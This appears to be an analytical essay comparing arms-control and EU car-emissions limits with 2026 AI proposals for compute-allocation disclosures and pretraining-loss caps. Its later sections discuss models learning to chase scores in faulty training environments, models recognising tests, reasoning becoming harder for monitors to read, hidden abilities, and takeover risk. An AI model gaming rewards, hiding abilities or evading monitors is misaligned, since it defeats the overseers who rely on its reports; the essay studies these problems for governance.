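In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles (underground silos and submarine launch tubes) for five years. This Interim Agreement came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it did not cover bombers or the number of warheads. Each side could therefore put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology known as MIRV.

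Launchers were easier to limit than warheads because satellites could photograph a silo but couldn't show how many warheads the missile inside carried. *SALT 1*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, at about 200 a year. The United States had stayed at 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles since 1967, but was fitting them with multiple warheads. A freeze on launchers therefore stopped the Soviet build-up but let the United States keep adding warheads.

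The United States eventually put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles, which raised the number of warheads on its 1,054 missiles from 1,054 to 2,154 without adding any silos. Its Poseidon submarine missile carried about ten. The Soviet Union followed some years later with multiple warheads on its missiles. Because one missile with multiple warheads could threaten several silos, each side had more reason to fear that the other might strike first.

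Later treaties moved step by step from counting launchers to counting warheads. The table shows how.

| Agreement | Main limits | Treatment of warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers frozen at existing levels | No count |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250, with at most 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles | One test with multiple warheads makes every missile of that type count as having them |
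| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Each type of missile counts as carrying a set number |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Actual warheads on each missile, but only one per bomber |

EBSCO's reference article *SALT I and SALT II treaties* explains that neither side could look inside the other's missiles, so in SALT II they agreed to assume the worst about any type its owner had tested with multiple warheads. START I and New START added on-site inspections, which allowed real numbers to replace assumed ones. But the US Senate never ratified SALT II, and in 2002 Russia withdrew from START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. New START expired in February 2026.

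The growth in warheads owed little to the freeze. The American programme was under way before the agreement, and multiple warheads were a cheap way to add firepower whether or not anyone limited silos. The freeze may have made them more attractive, because a country that could not build another silo had to get more out of those it had, but nobody can separate this effect from existing military plans. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* puts more weight on timing. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968 but began a year late, and in that year the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The article links the lack of any limit on them to this delay, and says the resulting growth seriously undercut the value of both SALT agreements.

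EBSCO judges SALT I far more favourably, calling its impact "tremendous" because the superpowers' weapon systems had grown in number every year until then. This overstates the change on the American side, where the number of missiles had been flat for five years. But if the Soviet Union had kept adding 200 land-based missiles a year, it would have had about 1,000 more by 1977, each able to carry several warheads once the technology was ready. If that build-up would have continued without the freeze, the freeze probably kept the eventual number of warheads lower, even though it did not limit the most important quantity.

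The best time to limit a new capability is before either side has it, because afterwards the leader has an advantage to protect. When drafters can't count how many units have a capability, they can still limit the number by assuming that every unit of a type has it once one has been tested successfully. They can replace that assumption with an actual count when inspectors gain access.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

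The European Union's limit on carbon dioxide from cars differs from the arms agreements because a government imposed it on competing companies. In 2007 the European Commission proposed that each carmaker's new cars emit at most 130 grams per kilometre on average, with an adjustment for weight. The rule became law in 2009, took effect in stages from 2012 and was fully binding from 2015. A company still at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have paid about €1,280 per car in fines.

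Regulators based the limit on a laboratory test they had already used for about a decade for consumer labels and limits on other pollutants. A professional driver takes the car through a fixed pattern of speeds on a treadmill while instruments measure the exhaust emissions. Every model is tested under the same conditions, so the results are comparable. But carmakers paid the firms that ran the tests, and the rules left loopholes. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how companies could tape over a test car's seams, remove its side mirrors and over-inflate its tyres.

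Reynaert and Sallee measured actual fuel consumption using records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers entered their mileage whenever they filled up, and the records cover about 266,000 drivers and 24 million visits to the pump. In the earliest models, real consumption was about 12% above the official figure. The gap was fairly stable until 2006 and then rose to almost 55% for models released in 2014. It grew for all ten brands with the most data. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy after the policy began was false.

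Employers paid for most of this fuel, so the drivers may have been more wasteful than average and the measured gap may be too large. There is less reason to doubt that the gap grew. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, also found a rising gap in European data, which reached a record 42%, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*.

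### Who gained from the gaming

Reynaert and Sallee then simulated the European car market to see who gained and who lost. They compared honest companies with companies that made every car look 5% more efficient than it was, first without any standard and then with a standard requiring a 5% improvement. In both cases they assumed buyers believed the false ratings.

| Effect of gaming, compared with honesty | No standard | 5% standard |
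|---|---|---|
| Buyers: effect of changed prices, per household | −€7 | +€232 |
| Buyers: cost of choosing the wrong car, per household | −€17 | −€17 |
| Buyers: total, per household | −€24 | +€215 |
| Average emissions per car | +0.4% | +6.3% |
| Profit of a company that games alone | +20% | +38% |
| Profit of the only honest company | −10% | −16% |

Without a standard, gaming the ratings deceives buyers, who pay more for cars that seem better than they are. With a standard, it also saves companies the cost of complying, and they pass part of the saving on through lower prices, so buyers gain even though the ratings mislead them. But if buyers undervalue fuel savings that companies could have achieved cheaply, gaming costs them about €375 per household. Average emissions rise by more than the 5% that honest compliance would have saved, because buyers also choose less fuel-efficient cars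 when the ratings hide the difference.

The last two rows of the table show why the gap grew across the industry. An honest carmaker loses profit if its rivals cheat, and the standard makes that loss bigger. Reynaert and Sallee caution that this is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, since total profits may be higher when everyone cheats. In that case the carmakers would have no common interest in stopping the cheating, and only an outsider who cared about emissions would want to stop it.

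### Whether the limit was worth having

The gap might have grown without the limit, for example because of heavier traffic or changes in the mix of cars. Reynaert and Sallee found much the same rise after allowing for the model, the month of driving, the distance driven and the car's age. But they had no carmakers outside the rules to compare with, and several countries began taxing cars by their official emissions at about the same time. Attaching money to the rating therefore probably made it less accurate, but the evidence doesn't isolate how much of the effect was due to the limit itself.

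It is less clear whether Europe was better off with the limit. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that official emissions fell by 14% after the announcement, but estimated that the limit cut actual emissions by only 5%, against a target of 18%. The costs to buyers and carmakers exceeded the value of this reduction. The policy had a small net benefit only after Reynaert counted side benefits such as less congestion and local pollution, and the correction of buyers' tendency to undervalue fuel economy. Stricter testing would have cost buyers and companies more but made the policy worthwhile overall. Without the weight adjustment that Germany had lobbied for, the limit would have cut actual emissions by 11%.

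The European Court of Auditors (2024), which audits EU spending and policy, was less positive about ordinary cars. It found that the real emissions of cars with combustion engines had not dropped, and that the significant fall in new-car emissions since 2020 came mainly from electric vehicles. The limit may be partly responsible for those electric vehicles, because each one a company sells lowers its average emissions by more than taping up a test car can.

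The EU began introducing a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. In 2018 the gap was 7.7% under the new test and 32.7% under the old one, according to ICCT figures quoted by the Italian news outlet Rinnovabili. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1% (ICCT, 2024). Carmakers had probably learned to exploit the new test too, although changes in driving could explain part of the increase.

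The EU also began testing cars on the road, but the limits in those tests apply to pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, not carbon dioxide. It also required new cars to carry devices that record actual fuel consumption. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* describes the first results, in which petrol, diesel and plug-in hybrid cars used fuel at rates well above their official figures. A later ICCT study used data from these devices in cars from 2021 to 2023 and found that the gap was still widening, most for plug-in hybrids, whose real emissions depend heavily on how often their owners charge them.

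Fuel use was a better target than test ratings, and governments could have chosen it from the start because they already taxed fuel. Gaming a car's rating doesn't reduce the fuel its driver buys, so, as Reynaert and Sallee note, it can't help anyone avoid a fuel tax. Where regulators have to use a test, they also need a separate record of performance in ordinary use and a schedule for correcting the official figures against it, because replacing the test once helped for only a few years.

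A cap on pretraining loss would also limit something AI developers can count. Before signing, they could agree on which related quantities to track and when to revise the cap.

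## Two proposals of 2026: safety compute shares and a limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed limiting the share of computing power that AI developers spend on capability research. A few days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Outsiders could check either quantity far more easily than they could grade Alder's search for unknown failures. Because both proposals set limits instead of offering payments, developers could comply without moving anyone from searching to reporting. The main risk is that developers would put the freed resources into related work the limit does not cover, as the navies did with cruisers.

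### Verified disclosure of computing use

Developers train and run their models on specialised chips and can measure this work in chip-hours. Outsiders see little of how a developer divides those hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose *verified compute allocation disclosures*, in which developers regularly publish the division and an independent auditor checks it.

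A developer would log every job on its chips, with the job's owner, length and the code or data it used. Because some chips are faster than others, it would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Software and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they make the developer's models more capable, and estimate how many chips were idle. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean want the figures to appear in a document where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial reports.

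Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors would need to establish both that the jobs they can see match the published division and that the developer has no hidden chips. Hidden chips would undermine almost any pact. Alder might promise to delay a training run, or to keep a new model from its own researchers for a month, and then break the promise in a data centre the auditors didn't know about. Disclosure would therefore be useful even in a pact that never limits computing power. It would also let Alder prove to Birch that it had slowed down, which would make it easier for Birch to slow down in return.

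The disclosures would measure how many chip-hours go to each purpose, but not what researchers achieve with those hours or how people spend their time. A searcher who reads logs of odd behaviour uses hardly any computing power, so if Alder moved 30 of its 70 searchers into writing reports, its disclosure might not change.

### Capping capability research

Larsen and Dean would then have developers shift chips away from capability research. They illustrate the shift with an invented company.

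| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They also count customer use as capability work if the developer later trains on it. This accounts for the missing one or two points in each column and brings the capability total to 66% before the shift and 20% after it.

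Capability work loses 46 points, of which 32 go to serving customers, 7 to the misuse classifiers and 7 to other research. Apart from idle chips, every permitted use grows to about 2.7 times its original size. The invented developer from the earlier examples, which divided 100 units into 10 for each kind of safety work, 50 for training and 30 for customers, would also expand its other uses in proportion. If a pact capped its training work at 15 units, it would allocate 51 to customers and 17 to each kind of safety work.

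Unmeasured safety work rises by 70% in this example, all of it taken from capability work. Most of the freed resources still go to customers, which weakens the effect on safety but makes the cap easier to accept, because the developer earns money from chips it can no longer use for research. The extra revenue might also loosen the cap. If a developer used it to buy chips until it had 4.4 times as many, it could do as much capability work under a 15% cap as it had done with 66% of its original chips. Drafters could avoid this by capping the amount of computing power instead of the share, although a fixed amount becomes more productive as researchers find better methods.

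Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems that do AI research, by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments and companies to use the year to prepare a more durable agreement. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. Progress could jump when such a cap ended, because developers could move their chips back to research within days.

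Their definition of capability work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, so some of the search for failures can count as capability work. Suppose that 4 of the invented developer's 10 units of searching do both, perhaps because the searchers train experimental models. Those 4 units then share the 15-unit allowance with the 50 units of training work. If the developer cuts both in proportion, it keeps only 1.1 of the 4 units. Its other searching grows from 6 units to 11.1, so total searching is 12.2 units instead of 17.

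The total is still higher than without a cap, but searching on experimental models falls by nearly three-quarters, and some failures might appear only in those models. The drafters could exempt searching that also improves capabilities, but developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary capability research as searching. Larsen and Dean accept that the boundary is hard to define, but they think its exact position matters little as long as no developer can make large capability gains with work that isn't counted as capability research.

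### Work under the wrong label

Once a pact caps capability research, a developer gains by putting some of it in another category. In the sample figures, a company that relabelled 4 percentage points of capability research would double its published share for other research, from 4% to 8%, without changing what anyone did. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the fuller version on the plan's own website, warns that misclassification can happen without outright deception. Engineers and managers would face many borderline cases, each slightly more convenient to decide one way than the other.

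Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because it would create strong pressure to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported the permitted 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the pact allows. The same error would matter much less under a 50% cap, so tight caps need more accurate auditing than loose ones.

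As a safeguard, the plan has each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If mislabelled work used a tenth of the chip-hours outside that category, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though readers would still have to recognise it from its description. The sample would show much less about searching, since a search project that used a thousandth of those chip-hours would appear in only about 3% of disclosures.

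### A floor on safety compute

A pact could use the same disclosures to set a minimum share for safety instead of a maximum for capability research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues similarly called on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Suppose the minimum for computing power is 25%.

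If the invented developer treated all its resources alike, it would raise its safety work from 20 units to 25, taking the extra 5 from training and customers. It values the two kinds of safety work equally, so it would spend 12.5 units on each. By this calculation, a floor on all safety work is better than a floor on measured work alone, which reduced unmeasured work in the earlier example.

The calculation depends on the floor counting both kinds of safety work, and chip-hours count them unevenly. Suppose a unit of large automated testing uses three times as much computing power as a unit of searching, which means reading logs and following hunches, but a unit of searching is worth twice as much to the members of the pact. In Baker's terms, the values of testing and searching are f = (1, 2), and their effects on the measure are g = (3, 1). A developer that meets the floor at the lowest cost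 does three units of testing for every unit of searching, when the best mixture would be one unit of testing for every two of searching. The pact then gets half of the possible surplus. Counting chip-hours better would not help, because the count is already accurate.

The floor also does not depend on the quality of the research. A safety team can use only so many chips well, because it has a limited number of people with good ideas. Beyond that point, it can still fill its quota by repeating old tests on more models or running experiments at a larger scale than they need. These chip-hours would teach researchers little, but they would not go to capability research either, so a wasteful floor could still slow the field down.

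Filling the quota causes diversion if it takes up the searchers' time, since somebody has to design and supervise even a pointless experiment. At Alder, the same experts do both kinds of work, so each one managing a large batch of tests is one fewer looking for unknown failures. The cap on capability research avoids this problem because a developer can comply by leaving chips idle or serving customers. Like other floors, the quota is most useful for a careless developer, which would probably use its first additional units for obvious tests it should already have been running.

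A company can also simply fail to deliver the computing power it promised, as reportedly happened at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave it the promised share and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

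The pledge's wording would have caused trouble even if OpenAI had tried to keep it. The 20% referred to the computing power of July 2023, and the industry's total was growing very quickly. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 1.25% of its total after four years. It was also unclear whether the team would get the whole 20% at once or a quarter of it each year. Outsiders could not check how much the team had received, and they learned of the shortfall mainly because people left and talked. Verified disclosures every two weeks would have revealed it much sooner, although they could not have made OpenAI keep its pledge.

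### What pretraining loss measures

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text piece by piece. The model assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that did. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Developers measure the loss on text that the model has not seen in training.

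*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, argued that better prediction is the source of most of what modern AI can do, and that other techniques mainly harness it. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. To start the process, he published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

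The measure has several advantages over the safety proxies in common use. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Pachocki argued that a single number reflects a wide range of abilities and keeps changing after models master a particular test. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pachocki considers that stage potentially risky.

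Pretraining loss has also proved more informative than the size of a training run. California and New York decide which models their laws cover partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods had let the company train stronger models with less computation. A loss limit would apply to these models regardless of how much computation their training took.

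OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own computer code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 scored 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the independent evaluator METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A limit on loss would therefore constrain developers much more now than it would have two years earlier.

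Pachocki named four difficulties himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Developers use different data and split text into pieces in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.
- A given loss does not say which dangerous things a model can do.
- Models also improve after pretraining, and the loss does not reflect this.
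- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by testing every developer's models on one shared dataset. They regard the second and fourth difficulties as problems of timing, which matter less to them because they believe developers should slow down immediately. They take the difficulty about later training more seriously, and it soon became the main subject of Anthropic's reply.

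### The push toward reinforcement learning

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He praised OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool. But he said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most importantly that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

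Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). The table gives figures from 机器之心, most of which also appear in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
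| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so a Claude model's loss of 0.279 cannot be compared with GPT-4o's 0.904. But among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

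Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and its November model, however, the loss fell by a tenth while the capability score rose by 16 points, so better pretraining probably contributed much of the gain. A limit set at Fable 5.2's loss would have blocked the November model. The table therefore shows that developers can make large gains without lowering loss, but not that a limit on loss would have no effect.

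Kaplan worries that a limit would give developers a strong reason to train smaller models and then apply much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous way to reach a given level of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the same concern and adds that developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

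Reinforcement learning rewards results. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Intense training strengthens this tendency. Some of the misbehaviour the company recently reported came from faulty environments. This is the multitask problem inside the model, and a limit on pretraining loss would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where the problem arises.

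Kaplan also said that Anthropic had put four models of different sizes through the same later training and then audited them automatically for misaligned behaviour. According to 机器之心, the scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The larger and better pretrained a model was, the better it behaved.

This is limited support for the argument, because the comparison covers only four models, and they differ in size as well as in loss. All four went through the same later training, so the comparison doesn't show what heavier reinforcement learning would do. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary and noted that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was taking a test, which may have made its result look better than it should.

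Strong pretraining could also make models harder to monitor, because monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their loss falls, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan acknowledged this risk but argued that AI monitors would improve as well, and judged that limiting pretraining without restraining reinforcement learning was worse. Developers do not yet have the evidence to settle this. An outside team could test it by bringing a small, heavily trained model and a larger, lightly trained one to the same capability score and comparing their behaviour.

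### Raising the loss on purpose

A developer could also meet the limit without slowing down. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a company that trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable.

Auditors would notice a missing letter, but subtler changes would be harder to judge. A company might change how it divides text into pieces, or train its model to predict several pieces at once. Companies sometimes have good technical reasons for such changes, so Larsen and colleagues doubt that auditors could always tell what counts as gaming. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that a company may have hidden.

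Kaplan added that customers never see a model's loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by making it look worse. A developer that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and an auditor could catch the lie. In the earlier formula for an imperfect measure, each unit of gaming burdened the developer as much as a unit of honest work, so a measure that a developer can change with almost no burden is much worse than the formula suggests.

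A loss limit would also reverse the incentive carmakers had to make their test results look good. A developer near the threshold would want its model to look weaker than it is. Buyers and regulators both checked carmakers' results, but only the other members of the pact and the auditors would have a reason to object to an understated result. Before anyone approached the limit, members would therefore need to settle the test data, the method of dividing text into tokens and the stage of training at which auditors measure the loss.

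### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly models improve when their loss does not change. Ivanov could not test the leading commercial models and instead used 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

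Ivanov measured each model's perplexity after pretraining, adjusted for differences in how models divide text. A linear equation using this figure and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Falling perplexity contributed the rest.

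If leading developers followed the same pattern, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this would still be better than nothing, and might be the right amount. Toby Ord, a researcher, had suggested that OpenAI's figures might exaggerate recent progress because OpenAI measures loss on code, which recent models are trained on more heavily. Ivanov's estimate eases this doubt, because the result was nearly the same for code, web pages and other kinds of text.

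But the 19 models came from a period without a limit, when companies divided their effort between pretraining and later training as they liked. A limit would change that division. Suppose the invented developer spends 25 of its 50 training units on pretraining and 25 on reinforcement learning. If a loss limit made it cut pretraining to 10 units, and it divided the other 15 among its remaining activities in proportion to their current sizes, reinforcement learning would get 30. If gains from later training grew in the same proportion, the 52% would become about 62%.

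The rate could also be lower, because reinforcement learning may run out of easy gains on a model that never gets better at prediction. Larsen and colleagues consider the question open. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training to produce an AI system that does research better than any human. Such a system could help build even more capable ones despite the limit. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, especially under a limit.

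### The case for a limit despite its gaps

Larsen and colleagues prefer other proposals but still favour a limit. They analysed a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower pretraining loss for at least the next few months. They expect that outsiders would notice serious gaming and that members could then amend the standard. The limit is incomplete because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, but it would do harm only if it replaced better measures. They think a working standard would more likely make it easier to add limits on later training.

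Their greatest worry is the *overhang*, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers could keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them in a large model. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or if it broke the limit. Thieves could also pass the methods to developers outside the pact. Larsen and colleagues answer that a temporary delay is harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time is worth, and that members might lift the limit gradually or never. They would support a pact much more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining methods.

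The unused research also affects how much a loss limit would help the search for failures. The table compares the rules for the invented developer, assuming a loss limit cuts its pretraining spending to 10 units.

| Rule | Measured safety | Unmeasured safety | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Cap of 15 on capability research | 17 | 17 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 51 |
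| Floor of 25 on all safety work | 12.5 | 12.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 28.1 |
| Limit on loss | 12 | 12 | 10 | 30 | 36 |

The limit on loss raises both kinds of safety work by a fifth. But it restricts a result, not spending, so the developer could keep all 25 units in pretraining research and save the discoveries for later, in which case its safety work would not rise at all. Even if safety work did rise by a fifth, so would reinforcement learning, and the searchers would have more of the models' most worrying behaviour to investigate. A developer expanding its reinforcement learning would also want people who understand how such training goes wrong, and many of those people are searchers. Hiring them for it would take people away from unmeasured safety work, even though the pact offered no reward.

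A cap on capability research does not have these two gaps, because it covers both reinforcement learning and research on better pretraining. But auditors have to sort thousands of jobs correctly, and the cap in effect becomes less strict as a developer buys more chips. A loss limit requires no sorting and stays equally strict however many chips a developer owns. If a pact included both, a company that hid capability research under another label still could not use it to train a model with a loss below the limit unless it also deceived the auditors about the loss.

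Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors in tests, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures for models that the public cannot use. Several measures cover more than one does, and a developer would find it harder to game them all at once. But members would have to agree on what to do when one measure rises and another does not, and each would have a reason to emphasise the measure on which it looked safest. Neither company has said at what value of any measure it would stop.

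## Ways to make stronger rewards workable

A pact that pays little or nothing for evaluation reports protects the search for unknown failures, but it may get too few reports. In the two-task example, when the two duties were worth the same and reporting earned no reward, Alder did half the reporting that would have been best for the two companies together. Economists have worked out several ways to pay more for measured work without drawing people away from their other work, although employers can usually arrange them more easily than rivals can.

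### Separating the duties

Diversion happens because the same people do both duties. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a factory worker who both runs a machine and looks after it. If someone else does the maintenance, the factory can pay the operator by the piece with less risk to the machine.

In Holmström and Milgrom's formal version, an employer divides many small tasks between two workers, who care only about how much they work in total, not which tasks they work on. The employer does best to make one worker responsible for each task, because sharing a task would mean rewarding both workers for it and exposing both to the noise in its measurement. The employer should also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other, even if the workers are identical. Workers would put all their effort into the best-paid task, so every task in a job needs the same reward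 strength, and one task that is hard to measure holds down the reward for all the others. Holmström and Milgrom needed extra assumptions to solve this version, and they call the results only suggestive.

A pact could apply this by requiring each developer to run its search as a separate team with a protected budget. Suppose a developer spends 10 units on measured safety work, 10 on unmeasured safety work (the search) and 80 on capability work. If the pact protects the 10 units of unmeasured work and doubles the value of measured work, the developer divides the other 90 units between measured work and capability work in the ratio 20 to 80. Measured work rises to 18 units, capability work falls to 72, and the search still gets 10.

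Separate budgets protect the search team's money and headcount better than its talent. Alder could keep 70 people on the team while moving the ten best into testing and replacing them with novices. Separation can also slow the searchers when testing produces tools and logs that would help them, so a pact should separate the budgets but let the two teams talk.

Members could instead fund the search outside the companies, by paying a flat yearly sum to independent researchers whom no manager at Alder can reassign. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should spend less time verifying companies' safety claims and more time forming and testing hypotheses about how people could lose control of AI, which is close to what Alder's searchers do. Cotra adds that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but gain far less than company staff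 from faster AI development, which gives them some reason to work hard for a flat payment.

These researchers would need access to unreleased models, and many would come from the same small pool of experts. Alder might also search less because others were now searching, much as a model developer can stop adding safety measures when a regulator makes the company that adapts the model responsible for safety.

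### Audits that follow good results

In *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999), one agent keeps both duties, and the principal occasionally inspects the duty that is hard to measure. The principal inspects when the measured result is good, and sets payments so that an agent who has done both duties properly gains from an inspection.

Suppose Alder can publish 60 reports instead of 30 either by hiring 30 people from outside the field for $20 million or by moving 30 searchers at no extra cost. One pact pays $30 million for the additional reports. Another pays nothing for them directly. Instead, if Alder publishes 60, there is a 50% chance that its search will be audited, and it receives $80 million if the auditors judge the search sound. They do so 90% of the time if the search is intact and 30% if it has lost 30 people.

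| Alder's choice | Gain under the plain reward | Average gain under the audit scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Keep publishing 30 reports | 0 | 0 |
| Move 30 searchers | $30 million | $12 million |
| Hire 30 testers | $10 million | $16 million |

Alder does best by moving its searchers under the plain reward and by hiring under the audit scheme, where more reports are valuable to it only if its search can pass an inspection.

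Inspectors more often visit developers with poor results. If Alder had moved its searchers, its results would be excellent, so these inspectors would never visit. Rivals could reward one another's good records with lighter inspection, but that would have the same flaw.

The scheme also changes the best reward in the two-task model. Suppose searching is worth 2, so that the best plain reward is zero. Each unit of reporting now adds 25 percentage points to the chance of an audit, and an audited developer receives 2 for each unit of searching the auditors find. Alder's average payment is ½mu, which cancels the ½mu in its costs that made the two duties compete. A reward for reports no longer reduces searching, and the best reward rises from 0 to 0.5. Alder then does 1.5 units of reporting and 1 of searching, up from 0.67 of each, and the joint surplus rises from 2.67 to about 3.6. Audits happen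 37.5% of the time, so they would outweigh this gain only if each cost more than about $2.5 million.

This approach depends on how well auditors can tell a good search from a poor one. In the hiring example, if they passed a depleted search more than 40% of the time, Alder would do better by moving its searchers. Members could make up for weaker audits with a larger prize, but $80 million for a favourable opinion already gives Alder a strong reason to impress the auditors with tidy notes and confident presentations, which would make the audit one more safety proxy.

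### Hidden or changing criteria

A developer can concentrate on the rewarded work only if it knows which work is rewarded. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, study a principal who keeps an agent uncertain about how much each of two duties will count. Only the agent knows which duty is easier.

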